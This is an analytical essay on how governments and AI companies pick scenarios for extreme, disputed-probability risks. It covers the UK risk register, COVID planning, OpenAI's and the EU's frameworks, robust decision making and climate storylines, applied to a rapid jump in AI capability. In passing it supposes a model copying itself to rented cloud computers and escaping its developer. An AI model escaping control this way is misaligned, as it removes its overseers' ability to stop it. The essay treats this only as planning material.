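In January 2021, the UK Cabinet Office asked engineers to review the method behind the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reports that likelihoods are fairly reliable for frequent events such as floods, but hard to estimate for malicious threats and events that have never occurred. The Academy recommended that likelihood should not be the main factor in setting priorities, and that impact and preparedness should count for more.

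The Academy's proposed alternative starts with several scenarios for each risk. Departments estimate the consequences of each scenario, then assess whether the country could prevent, withstand and recover from them. The results go on a matrix of impact against preparedness, and the most urgent risks are those with high impact and low preparedness. The Academy tried the approach on a flooding scenario with officials from the environment ministry and the Environment Agency, among others.

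A rapid jump would probably rank high on such a matrix, but so would many other things, because the Academy would consider any risk with a non-zero likelihood. Taken literally, that includes the mugger's magical powers. The Academy keeps likelihood as a secondary consideration, which presumably rules out absurd cases, but it doesn't say how unlikely a severe risk must be before planners can ignore it.

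Others had criticised the NSRA on similar grounds. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which drew on twelve interviews with civil servants, Hilton told a House of Lords committee that the NSRA did too little to explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. Parallel Parliament records that a member of that committee said in the 2023 debate that the system was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks.

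The government adopted many of the Academy's recommendations in its next assessment, but the 2026 register still ranks risks by likelihood and impact. One recommendation was that the NSRA focus on acute risks, with a separate but linked process for chronic ones. This probably made it harder for AI to enter the register, because the government classified AI as a chronic risk.

### The wrong pandemic and the twelve attacks

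Pandemics met all the UK's criteria for inclusion, yet the country was unprepared for COVID-19. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* notes that a pandemic had ranked among the country's most significant risks for over a decade before then. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), the chair said that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", because its plans assumed influenza. Parallel Parliament records that in January 2023, after about 211,000 deaths, the chair of the Lords committee recalled an earlier estimate that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100.

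The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after the outbreaks of SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, according to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*. It called the absence of such a scenario from the risk assessments "a fundamental error". NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024) says the Inquiry also found that planners had concentrated on coping with the disease instead of preventing its spread.

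This failure arose because planners used influenza to represent pandemics in general, not because of a likelihood floor. Covid-19 called for a different response from influenza. The older NSRA rules made such substitutions easy, since officials could leave out a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one. This saves work when one plan serves both risks, but planners have to check that it does. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios towards a wider range of scenarios.

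A government that adds only one AI scenario to its plans could be unprepared for a different one. For example, a plan for a foreign state stealing a powerful model would cover how to find the thief and respond diplomatically. It would be of little use if the model had copied itself to rented computers, because officials would then need to know which cloud companies could switch it off.

US planners relied on too many scenarios of one kind. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used 15 National Planning Scenarios to list the capabilities the country needed, and Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of these were about terrorism. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. If planners rank capabilities by the number of scenarios that call for them, one that helps only after attacks scores 12, while one that helps only in natural disasters scores 3 at most.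 Terrorism would therefore dominate the ranking even if each scenario were sensible.

Many capabilities, such as emergency medical care, are useful in both kinds of disaster, so the distortion may be smaller than it appears from the count. Mengesha and colleagues propose declaring a set of dimensions in advance, such as whether the harm is intentional, and choosing scenarios that vary across them. This makes bias easier to see, but someone still has to choose the dimensions.

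### Tests for AI scenarios

Sarma and colleagues borrow their test for including a scenario from defence planning. They advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and require preparation, especially where too little preparation exists. They want government agencies to include short AI timelines among the contingencies they prepare for, and compare them to a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which require plans even if people consider them unlikely. They also say that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones, though the influenza plans show the risk of relying on this too heavily.

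OpenAI uses a narrower test in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. In the version of April 2025, the company tracks a risk if it meets five criteria:

- There is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Evaluations can measure the capability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
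- The harm was not achievable in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

None of these criteria requires a probability estimate. Requiring that a capability be measurable could exclude a serious risk only because nobody has built a good test for it. OpenAI puts some risks that do not yet meet the criteria, such as AI acting alone over long periods, into a separate group for further research. The UK similarly keeps rejected risks under review.

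AI self-improvement is one of the three categories that OpenAI tracks. The highest threshold in that category includes progress equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Six months at that pace would equal two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI has therefore included a rapid jump in its policy without saying how likely it is.

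Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must assess four risks for their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, write scenarios for each one they identify, and estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or words. A company that thinks loss of control is very unlikely must still assess it, but can say in its estimate that the probability is very low.

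Company policies can still miss scenarios that cross from one category to another. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the examples of a model that escapes from its developer but fails to improve itself, and a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories. Mengesha proposes that an independent panel with rotating members choose the scenarios, and that developers, cloud companies and government agencies file their planned responses in advance.

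| Institution or proposal | Test for inclusion | If experts dispute the probability |
|---|---|---|
| UK risk assessment, about 2019 | At least 1 in 100,000 a year, within two years; for attacks, intent, capability and vulnerability | Officials can set the risk aside for lack of evidence |
| UK risk register since 2023 | Worst plausible version within five years, or two for attacks | The 2023 method adds a confidence rating and a range |
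| UK nuclear regulator | Natural hazards at 1 in 10,000 a year | Conservative estimates and a check on slightly worse events |
| US Federal Reserve | Recession comparable to severe post-war ones | The supervisor sets the scenario |
| Royal Academy of Engineering | High impact and low preparedness | Likelihood is secondary |
| Sarma and colleagues | Plausible, consequential and demanding | Planning goes ahead without agreement |
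| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five criteria, including a causal path and a measurable capability | Capability thresholds take the place of probabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Four fixed risks, plus any others the company identifies | The company gives its own estimate but cannot drop the four |

### Is plausibility a probability in disguise?

Several of these tests depend on the word "plausible", which can hide the judgement that experts dispute. Under the UK's definition, for example, officials arrive at the worst plausible case by discarding highly unlikely ones. One official may discard anything below 1% and another anything below 0.01%, and both will call what remains plausible. A numerical probability threshold is arbitrary, but outsiders can at least see it and argue about it.

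People can also easily mistake a good story for a plausible scenario. Adding details often makes a scenario more convincing, though each one makes it less probable. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance, even though every step seems likely.

People can debate whether a scenario is plausible by examining how it could happen. The Inquiry didn't need an annual probability to call a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Coronaviruses had recently caused two serious outbreaks, and planners had no good reason to assume that the next one would stay small. Under the UK's older test for attacks, officials similarly asked whether someone had the intent and the means and whether the target was vulnerable. OpenAI's first criterion applies the same idea.

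A rapid jump would happen through a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research. A sceptic who calls the jump implausible should be able to explain what would stop the loop, such as experiments needing more chips or new ideas becoming harder to find too quickly. Current evidence doesn't establish that either limit would stop it. A rapid jump is therefore plausible by this test, and people who give it a 2% chance can agree with those who give it 40% on that point.

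A mechanism that could produce a scenario is a reason to examine it, but not a basis for deciding how much a government should spend on it. Expensive measures are justified only if the scenario's probability is above their break-even point. The threshold for listing a scenario can be much lower, because analysing it costs so little. A $500,000 exercise that would reduce a $500 billion loss by 0.1%, or $500 million, is worthwhile if the scenario's probability is above 0.1%. The main constraint may be ministers' attention, since they can take part in only a few exercises a year and each new scenario competes with floods and power cuts that are certain to happen somewhere.

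## How can a planner find the scenarios a decision depends on?

A rapid jump could happen in thousands of ways, and an institution planning for a jump can examine only a few of these closely. Planners tend to pick the versions that seem most likely or most alarming, which may not be the ones that affect the decision. In robust decision making (RDM), planners test each option against many simulated futures to find the ones where it fails, then concentrate on those futures.

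*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making (RDM) as running the analysis backward. An RDM analyst starts with a plan and asks what would have to be true for it to fail. Analysts usually start with a prediction and recommend the best action for it, so their plan may fail if the prediction is wrong.

### From a plan to its weak points

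A water agency in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, used RDM to test a plan it had written in 2005. The plan would meet growing demand with 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it ignored climate change. Researchers from RAND and the agency first agreed on the options, six uncertain inputs, a computer model of the region's water and a measure of success. The plan counted as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate.

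The researchers then ran the model for 200 futures (other RDM studies use thousands), each with a different combination of inputs, and the plan failed in about 120 of them. They looked for a simple description of the failures and found that only three inputs mattered, and only in combination: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in the amount of water soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

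Finally, the researchers revised the plan and tested it again. The revised plan kept the same early investments but added a check every five years on the gap between supply and demand, with further action if the gap grew too wide. This cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water early, which failed in 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, even constituents and ratepayers who doubted climate change came to support the plan. They could agree that the old plan would fail in a much drier future without agreeing on how likely that future was.

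### Scenario discovery

With many inputs and thousands of runs, a planner can't easily see what the failures have in common. Scenario discovery uses a statistical algorithm, usually the patient rule induction method (PRIM), to find a short description of those failures. PRIM starts with a box containing every simulated future. It then repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one end of one input's range, each time making the cut that most increases the share of failures among the futures left in the box. The planner chooses one of the resulting boxes.

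Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Smaller boxes usually have higher density but lower coverage.

An invented example applies this to the regulator deciding how often AI companies must report. Suppose a company files a report on the day AI fully automates its research. The reporting rule fails if the company's software becomes more than eight times as efficient between two reports during the next year. In the software feedback model, growth depends on how long the first doubling takes and on λ − β, which determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The table shows how much efficiency grows over 12 months.

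| First doubling takes | λ − β = −0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10-fold | 16-fold | 38-fold | 5,700-fold |
| 4.5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13-fold |
| 6 months | 3.7-fold | 4-fold | 4.5-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.7-fold |

Annual reporting fails in six of the 16 futures. PRIM would first remove the bottom row, which contains no failures, and then the rows above it one at a time.

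| Futures in the box | Number | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 6 | 100% | 38% |
| First doubling within 6 months | 12 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| First doubling within 4.5 months | 8 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| First doubling within 3 months | 4 | 4 | 67% | 100% |

The last box is denser than the third, but it leaves out the failure at 4.5 months and 0.4, which is very close to the central estimates that Chan and colleagues used. The regulator should probably use the third box instead. It could also run PRIM again on the futures outside the last box, which would find the two missing failures.

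If companies report every six months instead, the rule fails in only two futures, both with a first doubling of 3 months and λ larger than β. If the first doubling takes 6 months or more, annual reports are enough for the first year whatever λ and β are, so the regulator doesn't need to settle the dispute over their values yet. The dispute would matter in the second year, when efficiency would grow about 1,100-fold if the first doubling took 6 months and λ − β were 0.4.

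### The Port of Los Angeles

In *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*, Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) used RDM to analyze a decision with a disputed extreme scenario. The Port of Los Angeles owns twenty container terminals that stand well above today's sea level and had not flooded in recent decades. Hardening a terminal, which means protecting it against extreme sea-level rise, is much cheaper during a major upgrade than at any other time. The researchers asked how likely extreme sea-level rise would have to be to justify hardening at the next upgrade, and whether the evidence supported a probability that high.

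The main analysis is about the underside of a terminal, where high-voltage cables run 2.8 metres above mean sea level. If the port hardens it, the port pays once and has no flood losses until the following upgrade. If it doesn't, and flooding becomes too frequent after τ (tau) years, the port has to rebuild early and loses the remaining value of the terminal. As a fraction of the cost of an upgrade, the saving from hardening is:

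saving = e^(−dτ) · (L − τ)/L − cost of hardening

L is the terminal's lifetime in years, and d is the discount rate, set at 5% a year. If flooding forced the port to rebuild after 40 years of an 80-year lifetime, the port would lose half the terminal's value, which in today's money is about 7% of the cost of an upgrade. Hardening would be well worth it at 1% of the upgrade's cost, but not at 25%. If flooding never becomes too frequent during the terminal's lifetime, the port loses what it spent on hardening.

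The model has 14 inputs. Lempert and colleagues treated four as known, including the cost of hardening, which they set at 1% of the upgrade. They estimated a joint probability distribution for three others, which describe the better-understood part of sea-level rise, from about two centuries of observations. They treated the other seven as deeply uncertain. Because three of these describe the spread of hourly water levels and move together, that left five inputs to vary:

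- the rate of any abrupt extra rise, for example from faster ice flow (0 to 30 mm a year)
- the year the abrupt rise starts (2010 to 2100)
- the spread of hourly water levels around the annual average (up to 10% wider than today)
- the terminal's lifetime (30 to 100 years)
- the yearly chance of flooding that would force the port to rebuild (5% to 50%)

The researchers generated 500 futures with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into 500 equal intervals and uses each interval once. For each future, they averaged the saving over 700 combinations of the three better-understood inputs. Hardening paid off in 173 futures and lost money in the other 327. In a few futures, it saved up to 20 times its cost.

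PRIM then gave three conditions under which the port would regret not hardening. The abrupt rise must be at least 14 mm a year if it starts in 2010, plus 0.3 mm for each year it starts later, so a rise starting in 2030 would have to be at least 20 mm a year. The terminal must also last more than 50 years, and the spread of hourly water levels must be at least 3% wider than today. The flood probability at which the port would rebuild mattered little.

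Of the 500 futures, 113 met all three conditions, and hardening paid off in 109 of those, a density of 96%. Hardening also paid off in 64 futures outside this scenario, so coverage was 63%. Lempert and colleagues compared the average savings inside and outside the scenario and found that the port should harden if it gave the scenario a probability of at least 7%, the break-even point. They had identified the scenario only after running the model.

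The scenario implies a sea-level rise of about 2 metres by 2100, near the top of published projections. The researchers estimated the chance of the first condition from two sources, a study of how fast glaciers can physically move and California's state planning guidance, and got 14% and 16%. For the whole scenario to reach a probability of 7%, the other two conditions would need a joint probability of 44% to 50%.

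That seemed too high, since no terminal at the port had ever lasted that long and a 3% wider spread was at the high end of the scientific evidence. In a separate analysis, the researchers treated every increase in the spread from zero to 5% as equally likely, which made the chance of an increase above 3% about 38%. That is too low to justify hardening the underside, even if every terminal were certain to last more than 50 years. They concluded that the port could reasonably decide not to harden it, even at 1% of the upgrade's cost.

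They repeated the analysis for three other facilities, each time choosing a hardening cost low enough for the port to consider.

| Facility | Height above mean sea level | Assumed cost (share of upgrade) | Break-even probability | Chance of the sea-level condition | Joint probability needed for the other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal top | 3.7 m | 0.1% | 11% | 14–16% | 69–79% |
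| Terminal underside | 2.8 m | 1% | 7% | 14–16% | 44–50% |
| Berths 206–209 | 2.3 m | 5% | 10% | 13–16% | 63–77% |
| Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing | 1.9 m | 25% | 14% | 34–35% | 40–41% |

The port estimated that hardening would cost about 25% of the upgrade at all four facilities. At that price, only the crossing merited serious consideration. Hardening would have to become 5 times cheaper for the berths, 25 times for the underside and 250 times for the terminal top before it was worth reconsidering. The crossing is the lowest of the four, and its scenario is much less extreme. Its lifetime only has to exceed 30 years, the shortest considered, so the scenario depends mainly on whether the spread of hourly water levels widens by at least 2%. If every increase up to 5% is equally likely, the chance of that is about 62%, well above the 40% needed.

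*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the study, also compares RDM with the conventional method for the terminal underside. The conventional analysis starts by putting a probability distribution on nearly every input, then calculates the expected saving for each possible lifetime. The chance that hardening pays off was below about 1% for lifetimes up to 50 years and reached only 16% at 100 years, so both methods favoured not hardening. But the RDM analysis also showed that the port's decision depended mostly on the least certain evidence, which was about ice and storms.

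The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that the abrupt rise starts in a single year and that a port with frequent flooding would rebuild the whole terminal, and it doesn't simulate different greenhouse gas emissions paths. If the port could add cheaper protection later instead, waiting would cost less and the break-even probabilities would be higher. That would strengthen the case against hardening the terminals and weaken the case for hardening the crossing.

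### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate instead of a wide range of futures. The planner sets a minimum acceptable outcome, then tests values further and further from the estimate until an option's outcome falls below that minimum. *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models* defines an option's robustness as the greatest uncertainty it can tolerate while still meeting the minimum. As *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* points out, the planner needs neither probabilities nor a known worst case, but has to say which outcomes are acceptable.

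The uncertain quantity can itself be a probability. In the earlier payoff table, waiting had an expected utility of 9 − 69p and preparing 8 − 33p, where p is the probability of a jump. Suppose the government's best estimate of p is 2% and it needs an expected utility of at least 5. Waiting meets this requirement for p up to about 5.8% and preparing for p up to about 9.1%, so preparing is more robust. If the government needs at least 7.5, preparing falls short even at 2%, while waiting is sufficient up to nearly 2.2%. With the same estimate of p, a government with this higher requirement should therefore wait.

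Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) compared RDM and info-gap by applying both to greenhouse gas emissions policy, given a climate that might cross a threshold and respond abruptly. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), a hostile review of their draft, reports that they tested four strategies across 2,662 values of the uncertain inputs. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Both represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures and look for strategies that perform acceptably across many of them.

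Info-gap and RDM treat gains and losses differently. Info-gap measures windfalls separately, while RDM analysts often use regret, the same shortfall that minimax regret compares. RDM analysts can also wait until the end to compare weak evidence about probabilities with a threshold, as they did for the port, whereas info-gap analysts rely from the start on an estimate that may itself be weak.

The hostile review argues that if the uncertainty is severe, that estimate could be a wild guess, and an option that tolerates small errors around it may fail badly at values further away. The review notes that Hall had earlier defended the method by assuming that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. That is a judgement about probability, which the method is supposed to do without. The review also criticizes the analysts for testing only values near the estimate when a computer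 could easily check all 2,662.

This is a serious problem for a rapid jump, because experts disagree about the starting estimate. If a government started from 10.6%, the mean of the five earlier forecasts, and needed an expected utility of at least 5, neither waiting nor preparing would meet its requirement, so it could not use info-gap to choose between them. With RDM, it would at least learn that preparing meets the requirement whenever p is below 9.1%.

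### What the method would need for AI

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a full application of RDM to a rapid AI jump. One online proposal is to build an open-source model of AI governance that could generate tens of thousands of futures, and perhaps to set up a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks. It warns that think tanks sharing one model could all make the same mistakes. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot of capability-based planning is related, but it starts from chosen scenarios instead of a simulation. Few planners go this far even on climate change, where the data are much better. *Lost in Projection* identifies only two climate risk assessments, 8.3% of its sample, that carried deep uncertainty into their planning.

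Applying this method to AI would require a model, a set of options and measurable outcomes. The software feedback model could form part of that model. Because more efficient software is not a harm in itself, analysts would also have to link efficiency gains to chip supply, the capabilities of new models, who can access them, and the damage that could follow.

The options would have to be specific enough to simulate. "Improve security" is too vague, but "let at most 20 people copy the model" is specific enough. The simulation could measure how many months pass before the government learns about a dangerous capability, the expected losses from a stolen model, and the benefits lost by delaying useful products. A simulation that measured only the first two would make heavy restrictions appear to have no downside.

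The results would also depend on how companies and governments behave, which nobody can predict well. RAND dealt with a similar problem in 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Its researchers ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs to find out when the guarantee would save taxpayers money. Only two inputs mattered much: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for.

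The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay for none of them, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* reports that almost any other assumption would have reversed that conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. Planners modeling AI development could similarly vary how long the leading company would pause after a warning, from no time to a year, without having to predict it.

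### Do the ranges bring probabilities back in?

RDM analysts choose which values to simulate, and leaving a value out is much like giving it a probability of zero. If the regulator in the earlier example had left out a first doubling of 3 months, annual reporting would have failed in only two of 12 futures, and six-monthly reporting in none. A sceptic and a worried forecaster could each choose ranges that supported the policy they already preferred.

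Readers can also mistake the share of simulated futures in which a plan fails for the probability that it will fail. Hardening the terminal underside paid off in 35% of the simulated futures, but the conventional analysis put the chance at no more than 16%, even for the longest lifetime. The 7% break-even figure also depends on weights, because the analysts weighted all futures inside the box equally and all those outside it equally. Sriver and colleagues acknowledge that the true threshold would be higher if the futures with the largest savings were less likely than the others.

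They reply that they use the sample only to explore what could happen, not to estimate how likely each future is. They chose ranges that were physically plausible and wide enough to include both futures where hardening was worthwhile and futures where it wasn't. They also argue that treating a deeply uncertain input as well understood is the worse mistake, because it can produce a policy that fails in futures nobody examined, while the reverse mistake requires extra computing. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, would start from the parties' differing views and find which combinations change the ranking of the options. A sceptic and a worried forecaster could then both add their values to the same analysis.

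This reply works well when planners use the simulations to find the conditions under which a plan fails, and then judge how likely those conditions are, as in the port study. It works less well when they choose a plan by counting failures. The water agency compared its plans partly in this way. A plan that fails in 25 of 200 futures is better than one that fails in 30 only if the futures are about equally likely or the failures are about equally bad.

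Wide ranges may be harder to justify for AI. The port's analysts could use physical limits on how fast glaciers move, but nobody knows a comparable limit on how much more efficient AI software could become. Widening a range also can't add a mechanism that the model leaves out. The reporting example assumes that companies always have enough chips for their experiments, so changing the first doubling time or λ − β wouldn't show what happens if they run short. To find that out, analysts would have to run the same options through a second model in which experiments compete for chips.

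## How are model ensembles combined with storylines?

Even a very large ensemble of simulations can miss something important if every model in it leaves out the same mechanism. Climate scientists have run into this problem repeatedly, most clearly with ice sheets, and now often publish a storyline alongside an ensemble. AI forecasters have no method as well developed, partly because they lack known physics to check a storyline against.

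### When models share a mistake

In an invented example, 16 models project sea-level rise. Each model has an error of its own, typically 10 cm, and they all share a further error, typically 30 cm, because they leave out the same process. If n is the number of models, the typical error of their average is:

√(shared error² + own error²/n) = √(30² + 10²/16) ≈ 30 cm

The disagreement among models shows scientists only the errors that the models don't share. Someone who assumed the models were independent would expect their average to be within about 2.5 cm of the truth. With 100 models, they would expect it to be within 1 cm, but its typical error would still be 30 cm.

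Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018), in *Storylines*, report that climate models share many structural errors, and that observations cover too short a period to test long-range projections directly. For example, most regional models only approximate the rising air currents that cause short summer downpours. Models detailed enough to simulate these currents show much larger increases in hourly rainfall as the climate warms, so an ensemble of ordinary models could understate the risk no matter how many it included.

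Averaging can also produce a future that no model predicts. If half the models show a region's storms shifting north and half show them shifting south, the average may show little change. AI forecasts have similar problems. Forecasters who all extrapolate METR's time horizon share any flaws in that measure, and averaging forecasts of a plateau and a rapid jump gives a moderate acceleration that perhaps neither side expects.

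### What a storyline adds

In climate science, a storyline must be a physically consistent account of a past or future event. Shepherd and colleagues assess whether the causes in a storyline are plausible, without estimating how likely the storyline is.

One of their examples is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. Heavy snow fell on 8 October, and two days later a warm front brought a narrow band of very moist air. Rain and melting snow together caused floods and mudflows, one of which blocked the only road into the Lötschen Valley. Weather models had not forecast the event, because they missed a very local air circulation that made the rain much heavier on one side of the valley.

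Scientists can study what a similar storm might do in future by keeping the winds the same and making the air warmer. Warmer air holds more moisture, so the same winds bring more of it to the mountains. Scientists treat the winds separately from warmth and moisture because theory, observations and models broadly agree about warmth and moisture, while models disagree about how winds will change. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026) gives this uncertainty as a reason for holding the atmospheric circulation fixed.

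A storyline of this kind is a conditional statement. If only one type of storm can cause a certain flood, then:

chance of the flood = chance of the storm × chance of the flood if the storm comes

The storyline is about the last term. *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024) places storyline studies among the narrowest conditional statements because their simulations start near a single weather state. Warming might triple the chance of a flood when the storm occurs, but if it also halved the number of such storms, floods would be only 1.5 times as common. In the Swiss case, Shepherd and colleagues expect warming to make rain on snow rarer in autumn and more common in winter.

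Storylines can also cover mechanisms that the models leave out. The Netherlands set up a Delta Commission after the 1953 flood, and a more recent one split sea-level rise into its components and asked how each might behave under extreme warming. It set out its evidence, including model results, traces of ancient climates and expert judgement, so that others could challenge it. When researchers later used a similar method and got higher figures, the Dutch Delta Programme commissioned a study of what those figures would mean for the country's safety.

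A storyline may reflect the views of whoever wrote it if neither physics nor open evidence constrains it. *Streamlining Energy Transition Scenarios to Key Policy Decisions* (2023) warns that storylines written with interest groups can favour the dominant groups, and that some prove infeasible when analysts quantify them. An AI storyline could also prove infeasible when quantified, for example if it required more chips than factories could make by the date it gives.

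### Two metres of sea-level rise

In 2021, the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, projected that the global sea level would likely (with a probability of at least 66%) rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if greenhouse gas emissions were very high. The panel added, without giving a probability, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets.

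A storyline explains how a large rise in sea level could happen. The climate warms strongly, and the floating ice shelves around Antarctica break up earlier than projected. Behind them, tall ice cliffs collapse and ice resting on the seabed retreats rapidly, while Greenland loses ice faster than expected. Together, these processes could add more than a metre to sea-level rise by 2100.

The IPCC drew this future as a dashed line, separate from the shaded likely ranges. The line follows the 83rd percentile of the most pessimistic distribution the panel used, so under that distribution there is a 17% chance of an even higher rise.

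The panel took about thirty years to arrive at this format, as Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) describe in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. The first three reports, from 1990 to 2001, left rapid changes in ice sheets out of their tables because the panel thought a large contribution from Antarctica this century was unlikely. In 2007, the panel decided it could not assess the likelihood. It estimated that faster ice flow could add up to 17 cm but left this out of the projected totals, so users who looked only at the totals could easily miss it.

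In 2009, Britain made its extreme case for sea-level rise a separate scenario. Its official projections used eleven climate models. BGS (2017), in its record of the data, notes that these projections did not form a probability distribution and that the models counted as equally plausible. The extreme scenario, called H++ ("high-plus-plus"), put sea-level rise around the UK at 0.93 to 1.9 metres by 2100. It relied partly on expert judgement and had no assigned probability. CEDA's *UKCP09* explains that the scientists included it because the upper limit of sea-level rise was so uncertain. They wanted users to think about the point at which existing defences would stop working.

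A revised extreme scenario can also make a project unnecessary. In 2008, the Met Office lowered its worst-case estimate of the rise in maximum water levels in the Thames Estuary from 4.2 to 2.7 metres, so London would probably not need a barrage across the estuary this century.

Weeks, Allison and colleagues (2025), in *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK*, updated the H++ scenario because it no longer reflected research on unstable ice sheets. Planners first test a decision against one extreme storyline taken from the IPCC. If the decision is sensitive to it, they compare their options and the costs of damage across a wider library of storylines. In the extreme storyline, the sea rises by more than 1 metre at every UK capital by 2100, 4 metres by 2150 and 15 metres by 2300. The fastest rise is over 100 mm a year.

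| Projection | Rise by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, low emissions | 0.32–0.62 m | At least 66%, given those emissions |
| IPCC, very high emissions | 0.63–1.01 m | At least 66%, given those emissions |
| IPCC, very high emissions and unstable ice sheets | Approaching 2 m | None given |
| UK H++, 2009 | 0.93–1.9 m | None given |
| UK H++, 2025 | More than 1 m at every UK capital | None given |

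### Showing readers the ambiguity

The IPCC's 2021 ranges come from probability boxes, or p-boxes. For each percentile, a p-box shows the lowest and highest values across the distributions. Two invented forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability illustrate this.

| | 17th percentile | Median | 83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Forecaster B | 2032 | 2045 | 2080 |
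| P-box | 2028–2032 | 2030–2045 | 2035–2080 |

Both forecasters would give at least a 66% chance that the date falls between 2028 and 2080. The width of the box, which measures the ambiguity, is 4 years at the early end and 45 at the late end, so the forecasters disagree much less about how soon AI could arrive than about how late.

The panel built two p-boxes for sea level. It had medium confidence in the first, which combined two sets of projections from groups of ice-sheet models. It had low confidence in the second, which added a model with collapsing ice cliffs and a survey of experts' judgements. For 2300, under very high emissions, the model with collapsing cliffs gave a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, and the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 metres. The average of the two midpoints is about 8.4 metres, which falls between the two ranges.

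Kopp and colleagues explain that the panel put both sets of results in its main tables because readers had missed or misread earlier caveats. The 2013 report gave a likely range for sea-level rise and noted that a collapse in Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used these figures without guidance from an IPCC author. The panel had meant the range to have a probability of about 66%, but four of the assessments treated it as 90% and the fifth as at least 66%. If the remaining probability is split evenly above and below the range, reading 66% as 90% cuts the chance of a rise above the range from 17% to 5%. Four of the five assessments did consider extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one cited the panel's note as a reason.

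Readers can also overrate a projection if it is displayed prominently. In Maryland's assessment, scientists moved a higher projection from a table into the text because they feared readers would give it the same weight as the better-supported ones. Kopp and colleagues, most of whom have worked on IPCC reports, say researchers still need to test whether the 2021 format works better.

A scenario's name can also mislead. The IPCC uses "low-likelihood, high-impact" both for outcomes that are improbable and for those whose probability is not well known, but readers will probably notice only the first meaning. The Met Office's *High Impact Climate Possibilities (HICP) glossary of terms, and guidance* (2026) uses "high-impact climate possibilities" for severe outcomes whose probability is hard to quantify. A planner could likewise call a rapid jump in AI "high-impact" without calling it unlikely,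 since its probability is disputed.

### Adding the jump to a forecast

A planner who can put limits on the probability of a jump can combine it with the ordinary forecast. In a hypothetical example, a government wants to know the chance that attacks using AI will cause more than $50 billion of damage in some year before 2030. Its analysts estimate a 5% chance if AI progress continues at its present rate and an 80% chance if there is a rapid jump. If the jump has probability p, the total is:

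5% × (1 − p) + 80% × p = 5% + 75% × p

If the experts agree only that p is between 1% and 15%, the total is between 5.8% and 16.3%.

| Chance of a jump | Contribution of continued progress | Contribution of the jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95% | 0.8% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 4% | 8.75% |
| 15% | 4.25% | 12% | 16.25% |

These figures are probability bounds, so the planner has no reason to treat the middle of the range as the best estimate or as more likely than the ends. The bounds also leave out any doubt about the 5% and the 80%. If the first could be anywhere from 2% to 10% and the second anywhere from 50% to 95%, the total would lie between 2.5% and 22.8%.

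The experts' disagreement matters only when a measure's break-even point falls between the bounds. If a security programme is worth its cost only when the chance of such damage is above 10%, the experts can argue specifically about whether the chance of a jump is above 6.7%.

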